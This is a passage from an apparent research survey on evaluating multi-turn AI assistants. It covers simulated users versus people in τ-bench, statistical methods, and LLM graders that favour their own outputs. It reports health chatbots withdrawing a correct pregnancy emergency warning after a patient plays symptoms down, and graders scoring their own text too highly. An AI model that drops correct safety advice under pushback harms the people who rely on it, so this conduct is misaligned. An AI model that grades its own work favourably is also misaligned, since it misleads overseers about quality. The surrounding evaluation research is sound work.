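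*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) repeated the 2025 design with models that look up documents before answering. Across ten models and 1.5 million conversations, answer quality fell by 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest. Unreliability rose by 47%. These losses are smaller than the 39% in the 2025 study, but the questions have short factual answers and each conversation is scored on its best attempt, so the difference doesn't show that models have improved.

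Training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports drops of at least 31% before training, and its training method recovers 75% to 100% of the gap. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to keep a short running memory. These models did better than models trained on full histories, even when both received the full history in the test. So the loss seems to come at least partly from how models are trained and not from a fixed limit.

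Models' scores fall by different amounts as a conversation goes on, which matters to someone choosing between them. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) follows six models through eight rounds of changes to a program. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost behaviour that had worked earlier, and later rounds rarely restored it. GPT-4o scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 after the first round but lower after the eighth (72.4% against 75.8%). In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' real questions, GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 17.0 points on the first question and 8.8 on the third. History may not explain all of the decline in scores, because follow-up questions may be harder, but a test with only opening questions would have overstated GPT-5's lead.

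### A correct warning withdrawn

Models in these studies mostly hold on to errors, but they can also abandon a correct judgment. Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three health chatbots on WhatsApp in *SIM-UT*, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both the simulated user and the grader. In one conversation with a chatbot for women in Kenya, the user is 32 weeks pregnant and reports that the baby is moving less. The chatbot correctly treats this as an emergency. The user then says she felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot replies that this can be normal and drops the warning. In another conversation, the chatbot accepts that bleeding at 18 weeks is usually no problem because the bleeding has stopped.

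Mittal and colleagues describe these messages as containing no new clinical information, which is slightly too strong, since a few movements or an end to the bleeding are new facts. But they don't make it safe to stay at home, and the chatbot should have repeated its advice. The chatbot would have passed a test that scored only its first reply.

At first, the Kenyan chatbot kept to its warning in only two of the nine scenarios in which the user downplayed their symptoms. After the developers revised its instructions and the software around it, versions built on ChatGPT and on MedGemma, a medical model, did so in all of them. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the developers changed the scenarios between rounds and revised the chatbot in response to the same kind of simulated user.

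Conversation history also carried over between tests. In the first three of four rounds, every simulated patient wrote from the same WhatsApp contact, so the chatbot addressed a farmer as the new mother from the previous scenario. Other failures came from the software that routes conversations. One rule closed the session whenever the user wrote something like "thanks", even if an emergency was unresolved. In a transcript, this looks the same as the model failing to follow up on the emergency, so Mittal and colleagues recommend checking the routing actions as well as the text.

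### Live and fixed histories

Each way of producing the earlier messages answers a slightly different question.

| Design | Earlier user messages | Earlier assistant messages | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live history | Simulated user | Tested model | Laban and colleagues |
| Scripted user | Written beforehand | Tested model | Tack and colleagues, mainly |
| Fixed history | Written beforehand | Written beforehand | The inserted errors of Sinha and colleagues |

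A live history shows how the tested model's own replies affect the conversation, including any problems they cause. For example, a model that guesses early has to continue the conversation from that guess. But each model gets a different conversation. If one chatbot asks the pregnant user three careful questions and another asks none, the simulated user may reveal a serious symptom only to the first, and the chatbots' later replies then respond to different cases. The simulated user's own drift adds to the differences.

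With a fixed history, every model replies to exactly the same text, so a difference in the next reply must come from the models or from chance. But the history contains words the tested model might never have written. For example, a model that would have asked about the melting snowballs gets a transcript in which its earlier answer was three hours. The test then measures how well it recovers from another model's mistake. If one of the compared models wrote the history, that model may also have an advantage, because the style and reasoning are its own.

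This matters less in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, where an earlier answer is just a number. When they let models write out their reasoning, the inserted answers no longer matched that reasoning. They tried to fix this by using a program to generate matching reasoning, and self-conditioning still appeared.

Tack and colleagues' scripted user is a compromise. It sends every model the same messages in the same order, but each model's conversation history contains its own replies. The script can't react to those replies, so if a model asks a question, the next message may begin with "Wait, I forgot to mention" and give some other detail. The researchers also offer a version in which a language model rewords each message to fit the last reply, which makes the conversation more natural but the models somewhat harder to compare.

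### Several continuations from one turn

An evaluator can also run a conversation live up to some turn, copy it, and continue each copy differently. The copies share a history that the tested model really produced and differ only in what the evaluator changes, so the evaluator can test whether that change affects the model's later responses.

In the case of the pregnant user, the evaluator would copy the conversation just after the chatbot's warning. In half of the copies, the user's next message plays the symptom down. In the other half, it is neutral, for example a question about what to take to the hospital. With H for the shared history, the effect of playing the symptom down is:

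```
effect = P(warning withdrawn | H, symptom played down)
       − P(warning withdrawn | H, neutral message)
```

If the chatbot withdrew its warning in 14 of 20 copies of the first kind and one of the 20 neutral copies, the estimated effect would be 65 percentage points. Without the neutral copies, an evaluator couldn't tell whether the user's message had mattered or the chatbot tended to forget its warnings. SIM-UT doesn't include this comparison, although the wording of the chatbot's replies makes it likely that the message mattered.

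Branching can also test the effect of the model's own words. The evaluator stops the conversation before a reply, has the tested model write that reply many times, and continues from each version. In the snowball conversation, some versions would contain an early guess and others a question. All versions follow the same history, so harder problems can't explain a difference in the final results, whereas they could in Laban and colleagues' comparison of early and late answers. The versions may still differ in ways other than the guess, such as length.

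The copies have to include everything that affects later turns, such as the database and the assistant's stored memory. Otherwise, information can leak, as it did between patients in SIM-UT.

The result also applies only to the histories the evaluator copied. Suppose one chatbot gives the correct warning in 90 of 100 conversations and another in 50, and each then withdraws it 20% of the time. Branching after the warning would make them look equally good, but the first ends with the right advice in 72 conversations and the second in 40. Branching is therefore better for explaining a difference between models than for ranking them.

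### Why turns are the wrong thing to count

A model that has made one mistake is more likely to make another, so ten turns from one conversation carry less information than ten turns from ten conversations. If N turns come in conversations of m turns each, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two turns in the same conversation, they are worth roughly this many independent turns:

```
N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)
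```

In 100 conversations of ten turns, with 80% of turns correct and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 turns provide about as much information as 182 independent turns. An evaluator who treated all 1,000 as independent would report a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 5.8. It is simpler and safer to give each conversation one score and calculate the uncertainty from those scores. SIM-UT covers more than 5,000 turns, but its before-and-after result for the Kenyan warnings is based on nine scenarios at the start.

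Eight runs of τ-bench's 115 shopping tasks produce 920 conversations, but eight passes on one task are little evidence of how the model would do on the other 114. To estimate how a model would do on new tasks, the evaluator has to treat all the runs of a task as a group. Handa and Azad, who ran each question five times, do this with a bootstrap. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly draw a new sample of questions, with replacement, and recalculate the difference between two conditions on those questions. The same method works for comparing two models, as long as both are scored on the same questions in each sample.

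### What pass^k mixes together

An average success rate doesn't show whether a model passes every task most of the time or most tasks every time. Yao and colleagues use a measure that does, pass^k, which is the chance that k runs of a task all succeed. If a model always passes half the tasks and never passes the others, pass^1 and pass^8 are both 50%. If it passes every task half the time, pass^1 is still 50%, but pass^8 is 0.4%.

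Raising the single-run success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, because it can count the same successful run more than once. In the earlier example of six successes in eight runs, squaring 0.75 gives 0.56, whereas pass^2 came to about 0.54.

Low consistency, like early stops, isn't always caused by the tested model. Suppose the same task is evaluated twice. In the first evaluation, the simulated user departs from its goal in 25% of runs, and the model fails those runs but succeeds in all the others. In the second, the user always follows its goal, but the model fails 25% of runs through its own mistakes. In both evaluations, the true pass^1 is 75% and the true pass^8 is 10%.

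The variation between runs can be divided in principle. Let q be the chance of success for one particular way the user might behave, and let p be the average of q over everything the user might do. Then:

```
p(1 − p)  =  average of q(1 − q)  +  variance of q
 (total)       (tested model)         (simulated user)
```

In the first evaluation, q is either 1 or 0, so all the variation comes from the user. In the second, q is always 0.75, so all the variation comes from the tested model. The pass^k score depends only on p, so it is the same for both evaluations.

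One way to separate the two is to set one model's temperature to zero and leave the other's unchanged. Laban and colleagues did this and measured unreliability in points out of 100.

| Temperature | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 1.0 | 49.8 | 41.0 |
| Tested model at 0, user at 1.0 | 51.0 | 31.8 |
| Tested model at 1.0, user at 0 | 38.5 | 35.8 |
| Both at 0 | 30.5 | 29.7 |
| Full instruction in one message, tested model at 0 | 6.8 | 2.8 |

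Lowering the simulated user's temperature helped for GPT-4o-mini, but lowering the tested model's temperature didn't. For GPT-4o, both helped a little. About 30 points of variation remained even with both temperatures at zero. Language models aren't perfectly repeatable at that setting, and one different word in an early message can change the rest of the conversation. Adjusting temperature therefore can't cleanly separate variation caused by the user from variation caused by the tested model. Branching separates them better for a single turn, because the evaluator can keep the user's message fixed and sample only the tested model's reply.

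The score should also reflect some of the variation in the simulated user's behavior. Yao and colleagues want an assistant to cope with different wordings of the same request, and one that fails when a customer is brief is unreliable. The score should exclude only variation in which the simulated user departs from its own goal.

Finding those cases requires examining the failed runs. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) attribute each failed run to the agent, the user or the environment. For each of 483 conversations between people and an assistant based on GPT 5.2, a trained model writes instructions that describe how the person behaved, and a simulated user given those instructions attempts the same task from the beginning. The researchers then check whether each replay succeeds or fails as the original did. Their simulated users caused fewer failures than those built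 with other persona methods. Reporting the share of failures that the simulated user caused would make a pass^k score much easier to interpret.

In a replay of this kind, the new conversation can diverge as early as the first message, so it isn't a branch. Its outcome can also differ by chance. If a task succeeds with probability p, two independent runs have the same outcome with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.75 this is 62.5%, so even a perfect imitation of the person would lead to a different outcome in more than a third of such replays.

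## How results with simulated users compare with results with people

Developers usually want to know how an assistant will do with real customers, but a benchmark with a simulated user measures how it does with a language model. Two studies from 2026 measured the difference by having people play the customer in τ-bench tasks. Both found that an assistant's success rate with simulated users differs from its success rate with people, sometimes by a wide margin. However, audits of simulated users in other benchmarks have found few serious mistakes. Both findings can be right, because the audits check whether a simulated user follows its instructions, and people given instructions often don't follow them.

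### 451 people in the customer's role

Zhou and colleagues recruited participants in the United States and had three people attempt each task, for a total of 495 conversations. The participants read the customer's goal, chatted with an assistant based on GPT-5.2, typed a stop command when they thought the task was finished, and filled in a survey. The researchers then ran the same assistant on the same tasks with each of 31 language models as the user.

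The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models as simulated users, up to 77.8% of the time. Chance probably raised the highest of the 31 results somewhat, but the margin of error on the 63.6% figure is only about four percentage points for this set of tasks, so chance can't explain most of the gap.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" for assistants. In one example, customer Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing Johnson, gives the name and zip code in a full sentence and adds that it doesn't remember the order number. The assistant finds the order immediately. The person playing Johnson types only "Daiki Johnson 80273", gets an authentication error and tries again with a user ID. When the assistant later asks the person to identify the order, the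 reply is "I am not sure". The conversation with the person takes eight turns, while the one with GPT-4o takes three.

Across all the conversations, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. A polite expression such as "please" appeared in 15.3% of people's messages, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulated users also tended to give more details at once and make fewer accusations. The researchers didn't vary these behaviours one at a time, so the study can't show which of them made the assistant's job easier.

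The human figure may itself be slightly too high. GPT-5 screened the conversations, partly to check that participants had followed the instructions, and the researchers kept only those that passed. This probably removed some conversations that failed because of the participant.

### How the similarity score works

To measure how closely a simulated user resembles people, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index (USI), which averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour: communication style, the amount and timing of information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each of these averages several measures, such as the share of polite messages. If M is the simulated user's value on a measure and H is the human value, the score is a Dice coefficient:

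```
Dice = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)
```

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. The result depends only on the ratio of the two values, so a small difference in a rare behaviour can have a large effect on the score. If people ask for clarification in 0.8% of messages and the simulated user never does, it scores zero on that measure, even though the difference is less than one message in a hundred.

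The fifth score is based on the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which compares the assistant's success with simulated users and with people at each level of difficulty. The researchers sort tasks into five bins by the assistant's average success across all the simulated users. With N tasks in total and n_b in bin b:

```
ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | success with simulated user in b − success with people in b |
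```

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The assistant passes 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones with a simulated user, but 70% and 50% with people. Both averages are 60%, but the calibration error is 0.20 because the simulated result is off by 20 points on both the easy and the hard tasks.

The sixth score measures how closely the simulated user's survey answers match people's, using the mean absolute error (MAE) after rescaling every answer to between 0 and 1. The index is then:

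```
USI = [ D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + 100(1 − MAE) ] / 6
```

D1 to D4 are the four behaviour scores. Comparing the three groups of participants with each other gives a score of 92.7, which serves as a realistic maximum. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

| Component | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D1) | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 | 30.8 |
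| Information (D2) | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 | 50.8 |
| Clarification (D3) | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Reactions to errors (D4) | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 | 80.0 |
| Outcomes, 100(1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 | 86.0 |
| Survey answers, 100(1 − MAE) | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 | 67.4 |
| USI | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 | 62.0 |

Communication style accounts for about 40% of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, while outcomes account for 4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest index scores of the 31 models, yet it matches people's outcomes as well as the groups of people match one another. So the index is a poor guide to whether a benchmark's success rate will hold for people, and the calibration error is a better one.

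The calibration errors also show how unusual the 77.8% is. The gap in the overall success rate can't be larger than the calibration error, and it can be smaller because errors in different bins can cancel out. The calibration error was below 0.14 for 21 of the 27 general-purpose models, so a 14-point inflation is near the top of the range and not typical.

### A good average that hides large errors

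Seshadri and colleagues ran a similar comparison, with GPT-4o as the assistant and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria as the users. They first ran each of τ-bench's shopping tasks five times with GPT-4o as both user and assistant. They chose 18 of these tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. Each participant attempted four of them.

The researchers' choice of tasks made the average success rate with the simulated user 50%. With US participants it was 45.2%. The calibration error was 15.1 percentage points, much larger than the 4.8-point gap between the averages, because the differences went in both directions and partly cancelled out in the averages. The assistant succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had never completed with the simulated user, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had completed three times out of five.

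Some of the first difference is probably an artefact of how the tasks were sorted. A task with a true success rate of 15% with the simulated user has a 44% chance of failing all five runs and being placed in the 0% group. Repeating the runs with the same simulated user would then also give a result above zero. The study used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to measure simulated success, so its calibration error is likely to be somewhat too high. Chance in the sorting doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0% nearly as well, although with three tasks in each group, one unusual task could have a large effect.

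The success rate also differed between groups of participants.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
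| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point gap between the two dialect groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. However, they recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between those groups. The size of the 19-point gap among older participants is less certain because the lower-scoring group had only 22 people. Differences between countries weren't statistically significant.

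A benchmark with a single simulated user would give one success rate for all these people, which would hide the gap. Describing the customer's background in the prompt doesn't reliably fix this. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated user a typical name and a home city, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India but rose by 8.6 for Kenya.

### Changing only the user model

Seshadri and colleagues also kept GPT-4o as the assistant and changed the model that played the customer, this time on all 115 shopping tasks.

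| Model playing the user | Success rate (mean of three runs) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The highest and lowest results differ by almost nine points, about three times the standard error of that difference. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing a customer, or it may have seen τ-bench's tasks in training, and the study can't distinguish these explanations. A developer who updates the simulated user and the assistant at the same time could mistake the effect of the new simulated user for an improvement in the assistant.

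Restricting what the simulated user can say should make the choice of model for that user matter less. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 516 tasks, such as returning a shirt or forwarding an email, in which the assistant has to ask the user for something. The simulated user has a short list of questions and answers. If the assistant's question matches one on the list, the simulated user gives the listed answer in its own words. Otherwise it deflects, for example by telling the assistant to decide. The assistant decides when to ask, so the simulated user doesn't have to steer the conversation.

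With GPT-5.5 as the assistant, the success rate was 39.2% when GPT-4.1 played the user, 41.8% with GPT-5.5 and 44.5% with GPT-5. Chen and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.2 points and conclude that the simulator is stable. The same calculation for the four models in the τ-bench experiment gives 3.5 points, so the improvement is modest. The improvement might be even smaller with a wider range of user models, since all three of Chen's came from OpenAI.

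The 5.3-point range is also larger than some of the differences the benchmark is supposed to measure, such as GPT-5.5's 2.9-point lead over the open model GLM 5.1. This would be harmless if an easier user helped every assistant equally, but both experiments used a single assistant, so they couldn't test that.

### Who causes the failures

The success rate can be lower with people even when the assistant does no worse. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, matched for task difficulty, and judged who was responsible for each failure.

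| Failed conversations | Assistant responsible | User responsible | Both responsible | Other cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With simulated users | 48.9% | 40.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| With people | 24.5% | 62.2% | 11.1% | 2.2% |

If these shares apply to all the failures, the assistant alone caused a failure in about 24% of conversations with simulated users and about 13% of those with people. The overall failure rates were 50% with simulated users and roughly 55% with people. The samples are small, but simulated users seem to make fewer mistakes than people do and to expose more of the assistant's, which doesn't fit the idea that they are simply easier.

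Some of the participants' mistakes come from the experiment. A participant learns a stranger's shopping problem from a paragraph of text and may overlook a condition. A customer returning their own air purifier is less likely to forget which item it is, although real customers do misunderstand questions and change their minds. Zhou and colleagues' participants were also role-playing. People in these studies are therefore a better standard than a language model but an imperfect substitute for real customers.

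### Ordinary chats and simulated users trained on them

Real conversations don't have the role-play problem. Liu and colleagues extracted a scenario, such as writing a résumé for an accounting job, from each real chatbot conversation in their study. Seven simulated users pursued the same scenarios with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. They compared the real and simulated conversations on eight features and used GPT-5 to label four of the features, including feedback and self-disclosure.

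The prompted simulated users gave much more positive feedback than people and revealed more about their relationships, past activities and plans. They wrote an average of 309 to 2,102 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users. They also asked for different things. In conversations about job applications, real users mostly wanted the chatbot to write or revise something, while GPT-4o-mini tended to ask how to improve a résumé. An evaluation based on those simulated conversations would test the assistant's advice more than its writing.

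A more detailed persona didn't generally help. When GPT-5.2 was given a persona written for the scenario, the distance between its self-disclosure and that of real users rose from 58.0 to 91.5 (0 means identical distributions). UserLM-8b, which was trained on real users' messages, was closer, at 22.7. It was also the closest on feedback, at 6.7, compared with 25.4 to 45.4 for the prompted models. It had an advantage because some of the real conversations came from the same collection as its training data.

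Liu and colleagues infer that evaluations with prompted users may be too optimistic, but they didn't measure how well the assistant performed. Naous and colleagues measured this on coding and maths problems, with GPT-4o as the assistant. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to UserLM-8b's more realistic behaviour, such as indirect wording and details spread unevenly across the conversation.

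The drop could also come from UserLM-8b's own errors. It conveyed only about 76% of the information in the goal, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o, so the assistant sometimes had less information. It also added a demand that wasn't in the goal in 43.8% of conversations, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. These demands included a new name for the function and a ban on Python's built-in minimum and maximum functions. An assistant that obeys an invented demand may fail tests written for the original problem. Real users might also leave out information or add demands, but the experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether 57.4% or 74.6% is closer to the result with people.

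τ-bench does have a human result to compare with, and there the objection looks largely correct. All four simulated users trained for the role or for human-like behaviour, including UserLM-8b, gave success rates below the human 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complicated instructions. UserLM-8b put 4.8 identifying details in an average message, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. It was probably out of its depth, since it had learned from chats without order numbers or store policies.

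A lower score is therefore not evidence in itself that a simulated user is realistic. The evidence that general-purpose models produce inflated scores still holds, though, because it comes from results with people and doesn't depend on the specialised models.

### Audits of the simulated user

Several benchmark developers have had people read conversations and mark the simulated user's mistakes. An error is *task-critical* if it can make a task impossible even for a perfect assistant, such as inventing a date of birth when the assistant asks for identification. Other errors are inconsistencies that don't affect the outcome.

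Barres and colleagues had two annotators check whether the simulated user in each τ²-Bench conversation followed its instructions, used its tools correctly and continued the conversation naturally. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, used a similar method to review two conversations from each of 97 customer service tasks at a fictional bank.

| Tasks | Conversations | With task-critical errors | With harmless errors |
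|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) |
| τ²-Bench, shop | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) |
| τ²-Bench, phone support | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) |
| τ-Knowledge, bank | 194 | 4 (2%) | Not given |

According to the caption of the τ²-Bench table, phone support had no critical errors, but the table and the main text both give 6%. With samples of 50, the difference between 6% and 12% could easily be chance, but the difference in total errors, 16% compared with 40%, is more convincing. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate to the design of the phone-support tasks. The simulated user has to operate a mock phone and report what it shows, so it has less opportunity to make things up.

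The bank benchmark's simulated user has explicit rules for important moments, and the language model improvises the rest. In one task, if the assistant freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The simulator makes task-critical errors in 2% of conversations, while the best assistant has a success rate of only 25.5%, so simulator mistakes explain very little of the benchmark's difficulty. In the airline tasks, a 13% rate of such errors would limit even a perfect assistant to a success rate of about 87%.

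Chen and colleagues checked individual replies and found 4 of 312 wrong, or 1.3%. The replies came from the simpler tasks, where the simulated user usually had only one or two facts to give. Together, the audits suggest that developers can make simulated users follow instructions quite reliably, at least when they limit what the user has to decide.

### Obeying the task and behaving like a person

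None of the audits compared the simulated user's behaviour with that of real people doing the same tasks. GPT-4o's polite, complete message about the air purifier and the person's "Daiki Johnson 80273" would both pass any of them, but only the person's message led to an authentication error that the assistant had to handle.

In the notation used earlier, an audit checks whether the messages drawn from p_user are acceptable. Realism depends on whether the whole distribution resembles the human one:

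```
obedience:   is uₜ acceptable, given G, Hₜ₋₁ and aₜ ?
realism:     is p_user( · | G, Hₜ₋₁, aₜ ) close to p_person( · | G, Hₜ₋₁, aₜ ) ?
```

Making a simulated user follow its instructions more closely can make it less realistic. A simulated user that always sends the same well-written message could have no errors in an audit and still represent almost nobody. People would probably do badly in an audit, since their mistakes caused most of the failures in the four-country study. Shi and colleagues report very few critical errors but acknowledge that their simulated users lack the varied expertise, local expressions and ambiguous wording of real ones.

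When an evaluation tests whether an assistant can apply a refund policy correctly, it matters more that simulated customers follow their instructions than that they act like real customers, because a customer who forgets half the request makes the result hard to interpret. An evaluation meant to predict how many customers will get their refund has to include the forgetful ones.

A simulated user can behave like a person without producing the same evaluation results. Kantharuban and Mueller treat resemblance to people and agreement with human outcomes as separate properties, and they found that simulation methods rank differently on each. They compare success on each task as well as overall, because overall success rates can match even when the results on individual tasks differ. For example, if an assistant passes only tasks A and B out of four with people, and only C and D with a simulated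 user, it scores 50% both times, but the result differs on every task.

### Ratings and automatic scores

The simulated user sometimes also rates the conversation. Zhou and colleagues tested such ratings by having language models answer the participants' survey about the same conversations. GPT-5.1, the model they examined most closely, rated the experience much higher than participants did. It overestimated how human-like the assistant seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the assistant's overall performance by 18%, but it judged task success slightly more strictly than people did.

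Part of the first difference may come from the study's chat window, which showed participants some of the assistant's reasoning and tool use and so gave them good reason to find the assistant less human. Self-preference could also contribute, since GPT-5.1 was rating another OpenAI model, but Zhou and colleagues saw similar patterns with other models.

Replacing the rating with τ-bench's automatic check gives a more consistent result, but the check often disagrees with the participants. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The association between the two judgements was weak, at 0.168 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were also nearly the same whether the assistant had passed or failed.

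The 70.6% isn't an error rate for the automatic check, because customers can be satisfied without knowing that the assistant changed the wrong order or broke the shop's policy. In other cases the check is wrong, since some of τ-bench's answer keys are incorrect or too narrow. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

Correct refusals add to the mismatch. If policy rules out a request and the assistant explains this properly, it should pass the automatic check, even though the customer doesn't get what they wanted. The survey had a separate answer for this, beginning with "No", and 81% of the conversations in which participants chose it had passed the check. Developers need to measure both whether the database is correct and whether customers are satisfied and would use the assistant again, because a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

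### Prompting for more human behaviour

One possible remedy is to tell the simulated user how people behave. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using a new prompt that asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
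| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| USI | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and the timing of information moved towards the human values, but uncertainty overshot the human value, and the simulated user showed less emotion even though it was prompted to show more. The similarity score fell by 6.3 points, and roughly all of the drop came from reactions to errors and the calibration error.

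The fall in the score for reactions to errors, from 73.6 to 50.1, may be less serious than it looks, because the score depends partly on rare behaviours. A change from 1.3% to 0.7% of messages in 50 conversations is probably only a few messages. The higher calibration error is more worrying, because it means the simulated results moved further from the human ones while some of the behaviour became more realistic. The experiment is too small to show that prompting can't work, but it does show that a developer has to measure the outcomes again after changing the prompt.

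### What a small human check should cover

Most developers can't afford to replace the simulated user with people in every test. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of assistants, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. That set should cover every domain in the benchmark and include both easy and difficult tasks, since errors at different levels of difficulty can cancel out. The developer should report behaviour, task outcomes and user ratings separately. If the developer also used human conversations to improve the simulated user, the check needs new participants and tasks.

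The four-country study is a reason to recruit participants who resemble the assistant's intended users and to report results by group. Otherwise, a good average could hide frequent failures for one group.

Most importantly, people should try at least two of the assistants being compared, so that the developer can see whether the ranking holds. Zhou and colleagues had people talk only to GPT-5.2, and Seshadri and colleagues used only GPT-4o. Their results show that simulated users can get the success rate wrong, but they don't show whether relying on simulated users would lead a developer to choose the wrong assistant.

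A small check can settle this only when the difference is large. If two assistants each succeed with about 65% of people, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 19 percentage points with 50 conversations per assistant, and about seven points with 350. Using the same tasks for both assistants narrows these margins somewhat, but such a check still could not confirm a lead of two or three points in simulation.

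## Graders that favour their own outputs and share their errors

A language model that grades the tested model can score it too highly for three reasons. The grader may give higher scores to text that resembles its own (*self-preference*). It may make the same mistake as the tested model and so mark a wrong answer as correct (*correlated errors*). Or the tested model may have been trained on text that the grader generated and picked up a style that the grader scores highly (*preference leakage*).

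Suppose an airline's assistant refuses to cancel a ticket bought yesterday, although the policy allows it. A grader that misreads the policy in the same way will pass the reply. A grader that reads the policy correctly may still rate the reply above a better one because the phrasing is familiar. Rewording the reply could correct the second grader's rating but not the first's.

### The first evidence of self-preference

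In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. The order of the two summaries often decided the choice (Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of cases when the order changed), so they presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

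The graders' choices showed a bias towards their own summaries, even without human ratings for comparison. If two graders agree about a pair of summaries, one written by each, their preferences for their own work should add up to 100%. The sum was above 100% for each pair of models.

The models could also recognise their own writing to some extent, and GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better, self-preference increased as recognition improved. They suspect that recognition causes self-preference but acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove it. Familiarity is a simpler explanation because it doesn't require the grader to recognise the author. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that found graders rate predictable text more highly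 than people do.

### 13,760 judgements of medical answers

Ansari and colleagues tested newer models on conversations as well as single answers. Each of the eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, both wrote answers and graded them.

In the first part, the models answered 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. Each grader received all eight answers to a question in random order, without the models' names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked the answers from best to worst.

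In the second part, the models played the doctor in 200 teaching cases. Mistral Small 3.1 played the patient in all of them and did no grading, so no grader judged a conversation in which it had been the patient. Each conversation had eight turns, four from each side, and the graders judged it at four different lengths.

| Part of the study | Calculation | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 8 graders × 620 questions | 4,960 |
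| Patient conversations | 8 graders × 200 cases × 4 lengths | 6,400 |
| Single answers, no scoring criteria | 8 graders × 100 questions | 800 |
| Single answers, model names visible | 8 graders × 200 questions | 1,600 |
| Total | | 13,760 |

The study measures self-preference in three ways. For each answer, r_own is the rank given by the model that wrote it (1 is best), and r_out is the average rank given by the other seven graders. Likewise, s_own is the score given by the model that wrote the answer, and s_out is the average score given by the other seven.

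```
answer rank bias     =  r_out − r_own
answer score bias    =  s_own − s_out
own-answer win rate  =  share of competing answers that the grader
                        ranks below its own
```

If the outside graders place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the rank bias is 2. The two bias measures compare verdicts on the same answer, so a model doesn't look biased just because it writes well, whereas a high win rate can come from either good writing or biased grading.

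| Model | Average rank from all graders | Rank bias | Score bias | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
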